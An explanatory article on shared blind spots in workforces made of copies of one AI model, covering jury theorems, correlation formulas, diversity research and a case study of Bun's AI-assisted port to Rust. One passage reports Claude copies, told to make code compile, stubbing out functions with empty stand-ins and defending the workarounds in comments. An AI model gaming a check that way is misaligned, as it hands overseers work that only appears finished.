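# Shared blind spots and correlated errors in workforces made of copies of one AI model

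## What is the worry about a workforce of identical AI copies?

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once, each with its own task. Given enough computing power, a single model could fill thousands of programming or research jobs. The worry is that such a workforce contributes less than expected for its size. The copies tend to overlook the same flaws and come up with the same new ideas. People with different schooling and temperaments would presumably overlap less.

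### How copies of one model differ

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program predicts text well and follows instructions, and afterwards they stay fixed. The weights hold whatever the model has learned about physics, programming or what a good experiment looks like. A copy, or instance, is one running process of the model, and all copies have the same weights.

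Copies of one model can have different contexts. A copy's context is the text it is working from, which can include instructions, notes, earlier work and messages from others. It can contain facts that the weights lack, such as the result of an experiment that finished this morning. But every copy processes its context with the same weights, so two copies with the same evidence tend to interpret it the same way.

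Even copies with identical contexts rarely produce identical text, because the software samples words at random. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. One different draw early on can make two answers diverge. But every copy starts with the same probabilities, which limits how much random sampling can vary their answers.

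Suppose a model answers a technical question correctly in 30 per cent of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 70 per cent. If a hundred copies vote, the wrong answer will almost always win, and with a thousand copies it is even more likely to win. If somebody can recognise the right answer on sight, ten copies are enough to give about a 97 per cent chance that at least one produces it. But if the model is right in only one run in ten thousand, a thousand copies have roughly a one in ten chance of producing the right answer even once. This is a blind spot in the strict sense, and random variation between runs does little to overcome it.

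### The scale, and why the count matters

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the most-used internal platform of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. An agent is a copy of a model that uses tools to work through a task, for example by editing files and running code. The 30,000 agents may include several versions of Claude, so the figure is an upper limit on the number of copies of any one model working there.

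The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Whether this is achievable depends partly on how much another copy of an AI model adds when thousands are already working.

The laboratory's present speed doesn't settle the question. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A doubling looks small for 30,000 agents, but their sameness is only one possible reason. Experiments take computing power, agents still fail at some tasks, and human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily separate these causes, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for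 its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### A company of Avas

Two participants in an online debate argued about whether an AI copy should count as one whole extra researcher, using an imaginary engineer called Ava as an example. One was an author of a growth model in which the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute, meaning processing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that uses it. The other criticized that assumption.

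The critic argued that running two AI systems side by side is unlike hiring two people, because people have different ideas, training and backgrounds, while the AIs are clones. The critic added that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time does not make its answers twice as good, because each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute.

The author replied that accuracy on a single task was the wrong comparison, since duplicate researchers would work on many tasks in parallel. In a thought experiment, the author compared n copies of Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher at a top laboratory, with n further hires. The copies bring no new ideas or training on their first day, but engineers retrain and come up with new ideas all the time, so the author did not expect this to hold them back much. The hires come from a limited pool, so the more a laboratory takes on, the further they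 will fall short of Ava on average. The author concluded that n copies supply about n times the effort, but granted that this is a judgement about flexible minds, not a logical truth.

The critic accepted this for a couple of Avas but not for a whole company of them, arguing that a large software firm staffed only by Avas would entrench her blind spots and biases, which would make it brittle. The critic also thought that science advances more often through collaboration and fierce disagreement than through a lone genius. The economist Philip Trammell made a similar point when he compared a hundred Einsteins with an Einstein and a Bohr. The critic distrusted the number of finished tasks as a measure of progress, and doubted that five instances of ChatGPT working on one research project would come up with ideas five times as good.

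Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the copies with different groups of people. The author compares them with people a laboratory could hire, while the critic imagines a varied staff and says little about whether they would be as good as Ava, so both can be right. Suppose that further hires would average 60 per cent of Ava's quality and that their thinking would not overlap. Her copies would do better than those hires unless sameness wasted more than 40 per cent of the copies' effort, but they would still do worse than a varied group of people as good as she is.

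The argument from retraining applies to present models less well than it first appears. Two human Avas would start to differ on the day of the duplication, because experience changes a brain. A copy of a language model ordinarily works with fixed weights. Whatever it learns on the job stays in its context and is lost when the job ends, unless the copy or the software around it saves notes. Only experiments can show whether giving copies different material to read would make them differ as much as different careers make people differ.

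### What the copies share, and what they are working on

Copies of one AI model can "think alike" in several ways, and one can occur without the others. They can share mistakes, as when every copy misses the same gap in a proof. They can share ideas, so that nearly all of them suggest the same few ways to make training cheaper. They can also share research taste, which is skill in choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. Taste differs from having ideas because a copy may well list an unusual proposal and then rank it last. Shared taste is also harder to correct than a shared factual mistake, which evidence has at least some chance of contradicting. If every copy ranks a proposal last, nobody tries it, so no result can correct the ranking.

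How much harm shared errors do depends on the work. If a laboratory has fifty copies rate whether an experimental result is sound and averages their ratings, individual errors may cancel out, but an error common to all fifty stays in the average however many more copies are added. In a search for ideas, only the best idea matters, so a copy that repeats an earlier proposal adds nothing but does little harm beyond the cost of running it. Shared taste can do more damage to a search than shared mistakes because it affects where the copies look.

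Similarity between copies matters much less when they divide up tasks that somebody has already defined. If a thousand files need translating and each copy takes a different one, every copy adds to the number of files translated, whether or not two copies would have translated a given file the same way.

### Sixty-four copies and half a million lines of code

A large programming job in 2026 shows how far this division of labour can go. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he moved its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept occurring in the old version. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner has a stake in this account because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December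 2025.

Sumner used about 50 workflows over the 11 days. In a typical one, a copy of Claude took an item from a list and wrote the code, two other copies looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies each. Before the translation, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. He also had a workflow write a second reference file on how long each piece of data must stay in memory, and he tested the procedure on three files before using it on all 1,448. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. None of the new code worked at first. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the workflow sorted by component and file and divided among the 64 copies.

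Sixty-four different minds would probably have added little to most of this work. The old code already determined what each new file had to do. The compiler and a suite of more than a million automatic checks then tested whether the new code was correct, and neither shares any weights with Claude. Two days after the first full run of the suite, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Early on, the copies got in each other's way when several of them worked in one shared folder and ran commands that set aside or wiped out unfinished changes. People sharing a folder could have had the same trouble. Sumner banned the commands and split the work across four folders.

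Uniformity also had an advantage, because Sumner had to correct shared habits only once. When told to get the code to compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner added one rule to the reviewers' instructions, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

Review is the part of the job where shared mistakes could do harm, because copies are judging a copy's work. Sumner gave the reviewers a different context from the writer's. They saw only the changed lines, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This worked often enough to be useful. In one case, the new code compiled cleanly, but a reviewer still noticed that it would release the same memory twice.

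Some faults got past both the reviewers and the tests. The post on Bun's website lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), most of them caused by code that looks identical in the two languages but behaves differently. In Zig, the code inside an assertion (a check that some condition holds) runs in every version of the program. The Rust form that Claude chose is left out of the finished release, along with everything inside it. One such line contained a step that the development server needed, so the server worked in test versions but failed in certain cases for users. Under Sumner's procedure, a writer and two reviewers, all Claude, should have gone over that line. This is consistent with a shared blind spot but doesn't prove one. The fault also passed the test suite, and Sumner reports no trial with reviewers from another model, so we can't tell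 whether a mixed team would have caught it.

The new Bun is in real use. The developer Willison (2026) searched the installed program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. Sumner puts the cost of the work at around $165,000 in model usage and guesses that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year.

Sumner himself had decided whether to rewrite everything at once or piece by piece, and whether to imitate the old design or improve on it. Those questions called for taste, and people still make many such decisions in AI research. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, which on the company's scale means that it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At the top level of the scale, an AI system would identify the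 problem, decide what needs doing, develop and test a solution and put it into use. Soni also notes, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached that level in August 2026. A taste shared by all the copies does little harm while people choose the questions, but it would do more harm with every choice that the copies took over.

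## How much can correlated errors cost, in theory?

In Bun's move to Rust, two copies of Claude reviewed what a third had written. People have long asked, about juries, how much a second opinion adds when it comes from the same source. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about how often a majority vote gives the right answer. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so learning that one of them was right does not change the odds for any other. Under these conditions, the majority is right more often in a larger group than in a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

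If voters err independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 65 per cent of the time with three voters, 75 per cent with eleven and 98 per cent with 101. If copies of an AI model met Condorcet's conditions, a laboratory could turn a mediocre judge into a nearly perfect one by running it about a hundred times and taking the majority answer.

### Why keeping voters apart does not make them independent

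Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* (2013) imagines a team of doctors who must judge whether a woman is pregnant, relying on a test that has given a rare false negative. The doctors can all be wrong together without discussing the case, because they all rely on the same misleading result. Other shared causes are easier to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared concepts, methods and hypotheses, and even noise or heat in the room. Copies of one model have the same weights, which are a shared cause on every question, whatever the context.

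Theorists can restore independence by considering one problem at a time and holding fixed the truth and everything that influences more than one voter. If the voters do not influence each other, their remaining differences are then normally independent. But this undermines Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Doctors may be right far more often than wrong over a career and still be wrong most of the time when a test they all rely on gives a false negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two assumptions are almost never justified together.

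Some correlation is harmless if it falls as the group grows. According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016), the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the average correlation between members is small enough. Ladha's condition allows less correlation in larger groups, according to *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008). A large electorate might meet this condition. Each citizen influences a few friends and has little connection with millions of strangers, so the average correlation over all pairs can fall as the population rises. Pivato proves a result of this kind for social networks that are not too densely connected. A laboratory can't meet the condition just by starting more copies of a model, because each new copy is as closely related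 to the first as the second was.

### The effective number of copies

The error correlation, written ρ, measures how far one copy's being wrong predicts another's being wrong. It is 0 for independent copies and 1 for copies that always succeed and fail together. Suppose n copies each estimate some quantity, such as how much a change to the training method will help. Each estimate has an error with variance σ² (the average squared error, if the estimates are right on average), and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average estimate is then

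σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding copies reduces the error that is independent between copies, but not the error they share. If a single copy's typical error is 10 points and the correlation between copies' errors (ρ) is 0.5, the average of a hundred copies still has a typical error of about 7.1 points. With a hundred equally accurate independent estimators, it would be 1 point.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of copies, which is how many independent workers would produce an equally reliable average:

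n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

As n grows, the effective number of independent opinions approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. The limit is two at ρ = 0.5 and ten at ρ = 0.1, where a hundred copies are already equivalent to 9.2 independent opinions. Even a correlation too small to notice between two copies matters when there are many. If 30,000 copies gave their opinions on one question and ρ were only 0.01, they would be equivalent to about 100 independent opinions.

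Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive the same expression for answers that are either right or wrong. They also examine what happens if the correlation falls as the team grows, which might occur if each added copy had more unusual material to work from. If ρ equals 0.5 divided by the square root of n, the effective number has no ceiling but grows slowly, reaching about 17 for a hundred copies and 196 for ten thousand. It grows in proportion to n only if ρ falls at least as fast as 1/n.

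A second model raises the ceiling in a way that further copies of the first cannot. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's version for mixed teams, two copies of one model have a correlation of ρ<sub>W</sub>, and two copies of different models have a lower correlation, ρ<sub>B</sub>. With G models in equal numbers and very many copies of each, the ceiling becomes

1 / [ρ<sub>W</sub>/G + (1 − 1/G)ρ<sub>B</sub>].

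If ρ<sub>W</sub> = 0.5 and ρ<sub>B</sub> = 0.2, the ceiling is 2 with one model and 3.3 with three. Adding more models with the same correlations cannot raise it above 5, because the correlation between models sets that limit.

### One model, two kinds of question

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, of which 70 per cent are easy and 30 per cent are hard. Each copy is right 80 per cent of the time on the easy questions but only 20 per cent of the time on the hard ones, perhaps because the obvious argument leads to the wrong answer. Overall, a single copy is right 62 per cent of the time.

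A large enough vote is almost certain to be right on an easy question and wrong on a hard one, where four copies in five choose the wrong answer. Adding copies therefore brings the vote's accuracy closer to 70 per cent, the share of easy questions, but never above it. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove this for any mix of easy and hard problems in which the chance of being right on a hard one equals the chance of being wrong on an easy one. Most of the gain comes early. A majority vote is right about 66 per cent of the time with three copies and about 69 per cent with nine.

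The correlation follows from how much accuracy varies between questions. Easy questions lie 0.18 above the mean of 0.62 and hard ones 0.42 below it, so the variance of accuracy is 0.7 × 0.18² + 0.3 × 0.42² = 0.0756. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. Dividing the first variance by the second gives a correlation ρ of about 0.32, so the ceiling, 1/ρ, is about 3.1 voters.

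In this example, the copies are independent on any given question. On a hard question, each copy has a 20 per cent chance of being right, whatever the others answered. The correlation appears only across questions. If all we know is that one copy was wrong, the question was probably hard, and the chance that a second copy is also wrong rises from 38 to 58 per cent. Someone who ran the model repeatedly on one question, or tested it only on easy questions, would find no correlation. The value of ρ depends on the set of questions as well as the model, so the same copies can have a low correlation on one test and a high one on another.

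If somebody can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program or checking a proof, only one copy needs to be right. The chance that at least one is right, called coverage, is nearly 100 per cent for ten attempts at an easy question and 89 per cent for ten attempts at a hard one, or about 97 per cent overall. If the same ten copies voted instead, they would be right about 69 per cent of the time. But if the hard questions were blind spots in the strict sense, coverage from ten attempts would be barely more than 70 per cent.

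### When the correlation is not enough

The effective number is exact for the variance of an average, but it can be a very poor guide to the accuracy of a vote. It works well in the example, since a majority of three independent voters, each right 62 per cent of the time, would be right about 68 per cent of the time, close to the true limit of 70 per cent.

If the copies are instead right 95 per cent of the time on the easy questions and 45 per cent on the hard ones, a single copy is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.33, almost the same as before. Three independent voters with 80 per cent accuracy would reach 90 per cent by majority vote. But as the number of copies grows, accuracy falls towards 70 per cent, because a large vote gets nearly all of the hard questions wrong, while a single copy gets nearly half of them right. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that larger crowds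 may do worse even when most problems are easy.

A single correlation cannot distinguish these cases because it describes only pairs of voters, while the result of a vote depends on how the whole group divides. Kaniovski finds that, under one set of assumptions about groupings larger than pairs, positive correlation always hurts a group whose members are right more often than not, and adding members can make the group less accurate until it passes a certain size. By his formula, if three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time and their votes have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right only 57.6 per cent of the time, less often than one voter alone. Under a different set of assumptions, with the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlation, he finds that correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy.

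When a question has many possible answers and the wrong votes are scattered over dozens of them, the correct answer can win with 20 per cent of the votes. Shared mistakes therefore do the most harm when the copies also agree on which wrong answer to give.

### Searching for the best idea

A laboratory looking for a better training method tries some of its researchers' proposals and keeps the best, rather than averaging them. Suppose the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, and the qualities of any two copies' proposals have a correlation of ρ. Each proposal's quality is then the sum of a part common to all the copies and an individual part. The common part raises or lowers every proposal equally, and it averages to zero over many projects. The expected gain from choosing the best proposal therefore comes only from the individual part, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that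 of the whole. Compared with uncorrelated proposals, the expected advantage of the best proposal over an average one is multiplied by the same factor.

The best of 1,000 independent proposals lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.5, this falls to 2.29, about the same as for the best of 55 independent proposals. The correlation is therefore equivalent to losing about 945 of the laboratory's 1,000 workers, but the best proposal keeps 71 per cent of its advantage over the mean. The loss in results is smaller because this kind of search has sharply diminishing returns, so most of the thousand would add little even if they were independent.

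The effective number for search also has no ceiling, as a comparison at ρ = 0.5 shows.

| Copies | Equivalent independent workers when answers are averaged | Equivalent independent workers when the best proposal is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | about 2,000 |

These figures depend on the bell curve and on the laboratory's ability to tell which proposal is best. If the judges are copies of the same model and have the same taste, their shared errors will also affect the choice.

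### Counting distinct ideas

A search can also fail because the copies propose the same thing many times. Suppose a copy asked for an idea produces idea i with probability p<sub>i</sub>. The chance that n copies all miss it is (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, so the expected number of distinct ideas among n proposals is

Σ [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>],

where the sum runs over all the possible ideas.

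If a field had 100 possible ideas and each copy were equally likely to propose any of them, 100 proposals would contain about 63 distinct ideas. Suppose instead that ten ideas together made up 90 per cent of the proposals, and the other 90 ideas shared the remaining 10 per cent equally. Then 100 proposals would contain only about 19 or 20 distinct ideas, which would take about 22 proposals if all ideas were equally likely. A thousand proposals would contain about 70 distinct ideas, which would take only about 120 if all ideas were equally likely.

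In this calculation no copy influences any other, so running the copies separately does not reduce the repetition, but changing the probabilities can. Suppose ten models each have ten favourites, with no overlap between models. If each model made ten proposals, the team would produce about 65 distinct ideas, slightly more than 100 proposals from the even distribution would, even though each model is as narrow as before. If all ten models had the same favourites, the mixed team would find no more distinct ideas than the copies did.

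The formula counts every idea equally, so it does not measure how much the missing ones are worth. The laboratory loses little by finding only twenty ideas if the ten favourites include the best one in the field, but it loses more than the count implies if the model avoids good ideas because they look odd.

### What diversity is worth, and what it costs

Statisticians and computer scientists have long combined predictions from several models, which they call an ensemble. A result that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in the mid-1990s, known as the ambiguity decomposition, relates the error of an averaged prediction to the disagreement among its members:

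squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their own average.

The social scientist Scott Page later popularized the same identity as the diversity prediction theorem. It holds for every question, without assuming independence. Suppose the true value is 100 and two copies both guess 120. Their average has a squared error of 400, and there is no disagreement to subtract. If a different model replaces one copy and guesses 90, the average is 105. The two squared errors, 400 and 100, average 250. Each guess is 15 away from 105, so the disagreement is 225. Subtracting that from 250 gives the squared error of the average guess, 25.

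More diversity can make a team less accurate, because a model can disagree with a good forecaster simply by being wrong. Suppose the new model guesses 20 instead of 90. The disagreement rises more than tenfold, to 2,500, but the members' average squared error rises to 3,400. The team's squared error is now 900, more than twice that of the two copies. Added disagreement helps only if it exceeds the increase in the members' average squared error.

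In 2023, Danny Wood and colleagues extended this approach to many other measures of error. They describe diversity as a third quantity alongside bias (the error that remains when a model's predictions are averaged over many training runs) and variance (how much the predictions differ between those runs). Changing the members to increase one usually changes the others too, so they treat diversity as something to balance against the other two rather than a goal in itself. For majority votes, they found no equally simple subtraction, because whether disagreement helps depends on which answer is correct.

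For voting, the statistician Leo Breiman had proved a looser but useful limit in his 2001 work on random forests, which are ensembles of many simple decision trees. The error rate of a very large forest is at most

ρ(1 − s²)/s².

Here ρ is the average correlation between trees and s is their strength, meaning the average margin by which the correct answer beats its strongest rival. On yes-or-no questions, s is twice the average accuracy minus one. For the copies that were right 95 and 45 per cent of the time, the limit on the error rate is 58 per cent, above the true 30 per cent. For the earlier pair of 80 and 20 per cent, the limit is above 100 per cent and so rules nothing out. The limit is mainly useful for showing how accuracy and correlation trade off. If the correlation in the 95-and-45 case halved but average accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent, the limit would rise from 58 to 86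 per cent. The actual error might not rise, but Breiman's result would give no reason to expect an improvement.

Adding voters to a simple majority vote can make it less accurate, even when the voters are fully independent. A voter who is right 80 per cent of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. That majority is right only 74 per cent of the time, because the two weaker voters can outvote the better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a trade-off between the average quality of the voters and the advantage of numbers. Giving the better voter more weight would avoid the loss, but requires knowing which voter is better.

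Lower error correlation helps a large team more than a small one. Suppose copies of one model have an error correlation of 0.5 and the members of a more varied team have one of 0.2. In a team of three, averaging favours the varied members only if their individual error variance is less than about 1.4 times that of the copies. In a very large team, that limit rises to 2.5 times. As the team grows, averaging cancels more of the members' independent errors, so the errors they share matter more. A laboratory that runs thousands of copies could therefore accept a larger loss of individual quality in exchange for variety than a committee could, provided the members all answer the same question rather than work on separate tasks.

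*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), from the Fudan Institute on Networking Systems of AI, gives a condition that guarantees a varied team of three language models will outperform a less varied team whose members are more accurate on average. The paper assumes a simplified pattern of answers to four-choice questions. Under that assumption, the varied team does better if its gain from sharing fewer errors and agreeing less on particular wrong answers exceeds its loss in average accuracy plus a correction for mistakes that already cancel out in the more accurate team. It can also do better without meeting this condition. The researchers then chose teams of three from 11 models of similar size, using a score that gave far more weight to accuracy than to difference. On seven multiple-choice tests, these teams averaged 75.5 per cent, against 74.7 per cent for teams made up of the three most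 accurate models. The gain is small, but much of each model's individual error remains in a team of three, so diversity can help less than it would in a large workforce.

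## Do diverse groups of human researchers discover more than uniform ones?

Variety improves an average because different errors partly cancel. It can also help in a search for better solutions, because one researcher may see an improvement where the others are stuck. Hong and Page (2004) built the best-known formal model of this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They concluded that a team picked at random from a large pool of capable people can do better than a team of the pool's best individuals. Their slogan for this is "diversity trumps ability". They use "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and look for solutions, not differences in race, gender or age.

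### Searching around a ring

In Hong and Page's simulation, 2,000 possible solutions lie around a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three different jumps, each between 1 and 12 steps long. A solver with the jumps 2, 5 and 9 that starts at point 100 checks point 102 and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries 5 from its current point, then 9, then 2 again, and stops when none of the three jumps leads to a higher value. In a team, each member starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends at a point that no member can improve on.

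Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible solvers by how well they did alone and compared the best ten with ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten reached an average value of 92.56 and the random ten 94.53. The best solvers tended to use the same few jumps, so they got stuck in the same places. With teams of 20, the averages were closer, at 93.78 for the best and 94.72 for the random team, partly because the best 20 were more varied than the best ten.

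The solvers in this model differ very little in ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, while the best ten together reached 93.2 and a random ten reached 94.7. Ten copies of the best solver would have scored only 87.3, because every copy would stop where the first one had. Replacing the copies with the ten best solvers gains 5.9 points, and replacing those with the random ten, which are less able but more varied, gains another 1.5. The famous result concerns the 1.5-point gain, but the 5.9-point gain matters more for a workforce of copies.

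### Is the theorem about clones?

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that solvers never move to a worse solution, that no solver always finds the best one, and that one solver does better alone than any other. It also assumes that wherever one solver is stuck short of the best solution, another in the pool can find an improvement. Under these assumptions, there are team sizes at which a random team beats a team of the best individuals picked from a large enough sample of solvers.

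In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the Hong-Page theorem trivial and used dice to explain why. Suppose the pool has six solvers, one for each face of a die, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty rolls give a team that almost certainly includes all six. Ten thousand rolls give far more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver. By assumption, all six together always find the best solution, while the best solver alone does not always find it. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with copies of one member. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the same objection. Hong and Page had acknowledged that identical team members were a by-product of their simplified proof, and wrote that in a more general version the best solvers are only similar.

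The objection counts heavily against using the theorem as advice on hiring people, because nobody can hire fifty copies of one applicant. An AI laboratory, however, can staff a team with copies of one model. But the proof also requires that fifty copies achieve no more than one, which Thompson considers artificial because it rules out any sensible division of work. She writes that ten copies of an algorithm for painting a house would paint the same wall ten times. Copies of a language model can divide the work if somebody assigns them different parts of it.

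Thompson also found a gap in the proof. If two solutions have equal value, a team can move back and forth between them without improving. Assuming that no two solutions have equal value closes the gap. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that Page's 2007 book had already added a sufficient assumption.

### Randomness, coverage and expertise

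Thompson's other main objection was that the simulation shows the value of randomness, which computer scientists had long used to improve algorithms. The teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But that measure is poor, because it compares jumps position by position and so treats the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although they contain the same jumps.

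Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation with teams of nine, and the random team won on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 rings. They then built teams without any randomness to include as many different jumps as possible. These teams did significantly better than random ones, so the benefit comes from the range of jumps in a team rather than from choosing its members at random. Singer separately defended the same conclusion in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn rejected Thompson's mathematical criticisms but thought her discussion of randomization valuable.

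The ring favours random teams because it has only twelve possible jumps. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that in nearly half of cases the ten random solvers together have all twelve, so they can search exhaustively. Research fields have far more than twelve methods, and a small team would rarely know them all.

Expertise can help little on the ring because the values are random, so the best solver on one ring has no particular advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues made smoother rings by setting random values only every few steps and connecting them with straight lines. Some solvers then did well on ring after ring, as experts would. Once the random values were more than about four steps apart on average, teams of the best solvers narrowly beat random teams. At six steps, the best solvers' teams scored 0.760 and the random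 teams scored 0.756.

Larger teams and a wider choice of jumps shifted the advantage back towards random teams, as did having all members search from the same point at once and then continue from the best result. Reijula and Kuorikoski saw a similar pattern when they added a staircase of rising values that only certain jumps could climb. Small teams on simple staircases did better when chosen for ability, and large teams on complex staircases did slightly better when chosen for variety. A workforce of thousands on hard problems seems closer to the second case, but this is a long extrapolation because Grim and colleagues tested only teams of three, six and nine.

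Mayo-Wilson, commenting on the model, takes it to show that choosing the best individuals is not necessarily the best way to form a team. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases but defends the mechanism behind it, "baton-passing", in which one person continues from where another stopped.

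### Identical scientists who choose different methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that competition for credit can lead researchers to divide themselves among several methods even if they all agree about which is most promising.

Suppose nine identical scientists can use method A, which has a 60 per cent chance of working, or method B, which has a 30 per cent chance. One person is enough to make a method succeed if it can succeed at all, and everyone who used a successful method shares the credit for it equally. If all nine choose A, each can expect 0.6/9, or about 0.067 of a full share of credit. Someone who switches to B and works there alone can expect 0.3. More will follow until six are using A and three are using B, when each expects 0.1 and nobody gains by moving. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that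 at least one works has risen from 60 to 72 per cent. (Kitcher's own version is more realistic, because a method's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it.)

A laboratory that runs copies of a model doesn't need a credit system to divide the work, since it can assign six copies to A and three to B. Assigning copies to different methods can therefore substitute for having researchers who think differently, provided somebody has thought of both methods and estimated their chances roughly correctly. If the nine scientists all wrongly put B's chances at 5 per cent, none would switch to B, because 0.05 is less than 0.067. A laboratory that used the same estimate to assign its copies might well leave B out too.

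### Mavericks and followers

In Kitcher's model, scientists know their options in advance, but Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated scientists who have to find them in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). The scientists move across a map where each point is an approach to a topic, and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Some climb uphill and ignore everyone else. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already taken, and "mavericks" avoid them. A population of followers did worse than one of scientists who ignored each other, and a population of mavericks did far better than either. In mixed populations, mavericks also made followers more productive.

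The population of mavericks is uniform, in that every member follows the same rule. They spread out because the rule is to go where the others have not been. Copies of one model could also follow such a rule, if they had a record of what the others had tried and could recognise when they were repeating it.

Later work weakened the case for mavericks. Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) found errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions and showed that deliberately seeking new approaches is not always the best strategy. Johanna Thoma (2015) argued that the original rules for movement were implausible. In her version, a mixture of explorers and followers does better than either alone, as long as scientists are flexible enough in choosing their next project and know enough about distant work. The benefit of mixing the two therefore depends on details of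 the model that nobody has measured in real research.

### How fast news should travel

In 1954 a study of stomach samples from more than a thousand patients found no bacteria, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. Kevin Zollman used the case in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) to argue that a scientific community can share results too efficiently. If one misleading study reaches everyone at once, everyone may stop testing the idea it appears to refute.

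In the simplest version of his model, doctors know how well an old treatment works, but not whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently looks better and sees the results of the doctors connected to them. Communities where every doctor was connected to every other settled faster, but more often on the worse treatment, than communities where each doctor saw only two neighbours' results. The less connected communities were more reliable because a run of bad luck with the new treatment in one place left doctors elsewhere still trying it.

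Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that this benefit appears only when learning is hard, with few scientists, small studies and treatments that differ very little. Under other conditions, more connections bring faster agreement with hardly any loss of reliability. On this model, a laboratory with thousands of agents and large experiments would therefore have little reason to restrict communication between the agents.

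But the model depends on the doctors starting with different opinions. They all reason in the same way, but some initially think the new treatment is better and so try it. If they all started with the same low opinion of it, none would test it, and no pattern of communication would help. Copies of one AI model may start in a similar position unless they receive different evidence or instructions.

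### One AI adviser for a hundred scientists

In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 scientists who could all consult the same AI system. They used an NK landscape, which represents a problem as N yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depends on K others. If K were 0, a scientist could reach the best solution by improving one choice at a time. A higher K creates more combinations that no single change can improve, even though better combinations exist. The simulation had 20 choices, each depending on five others.

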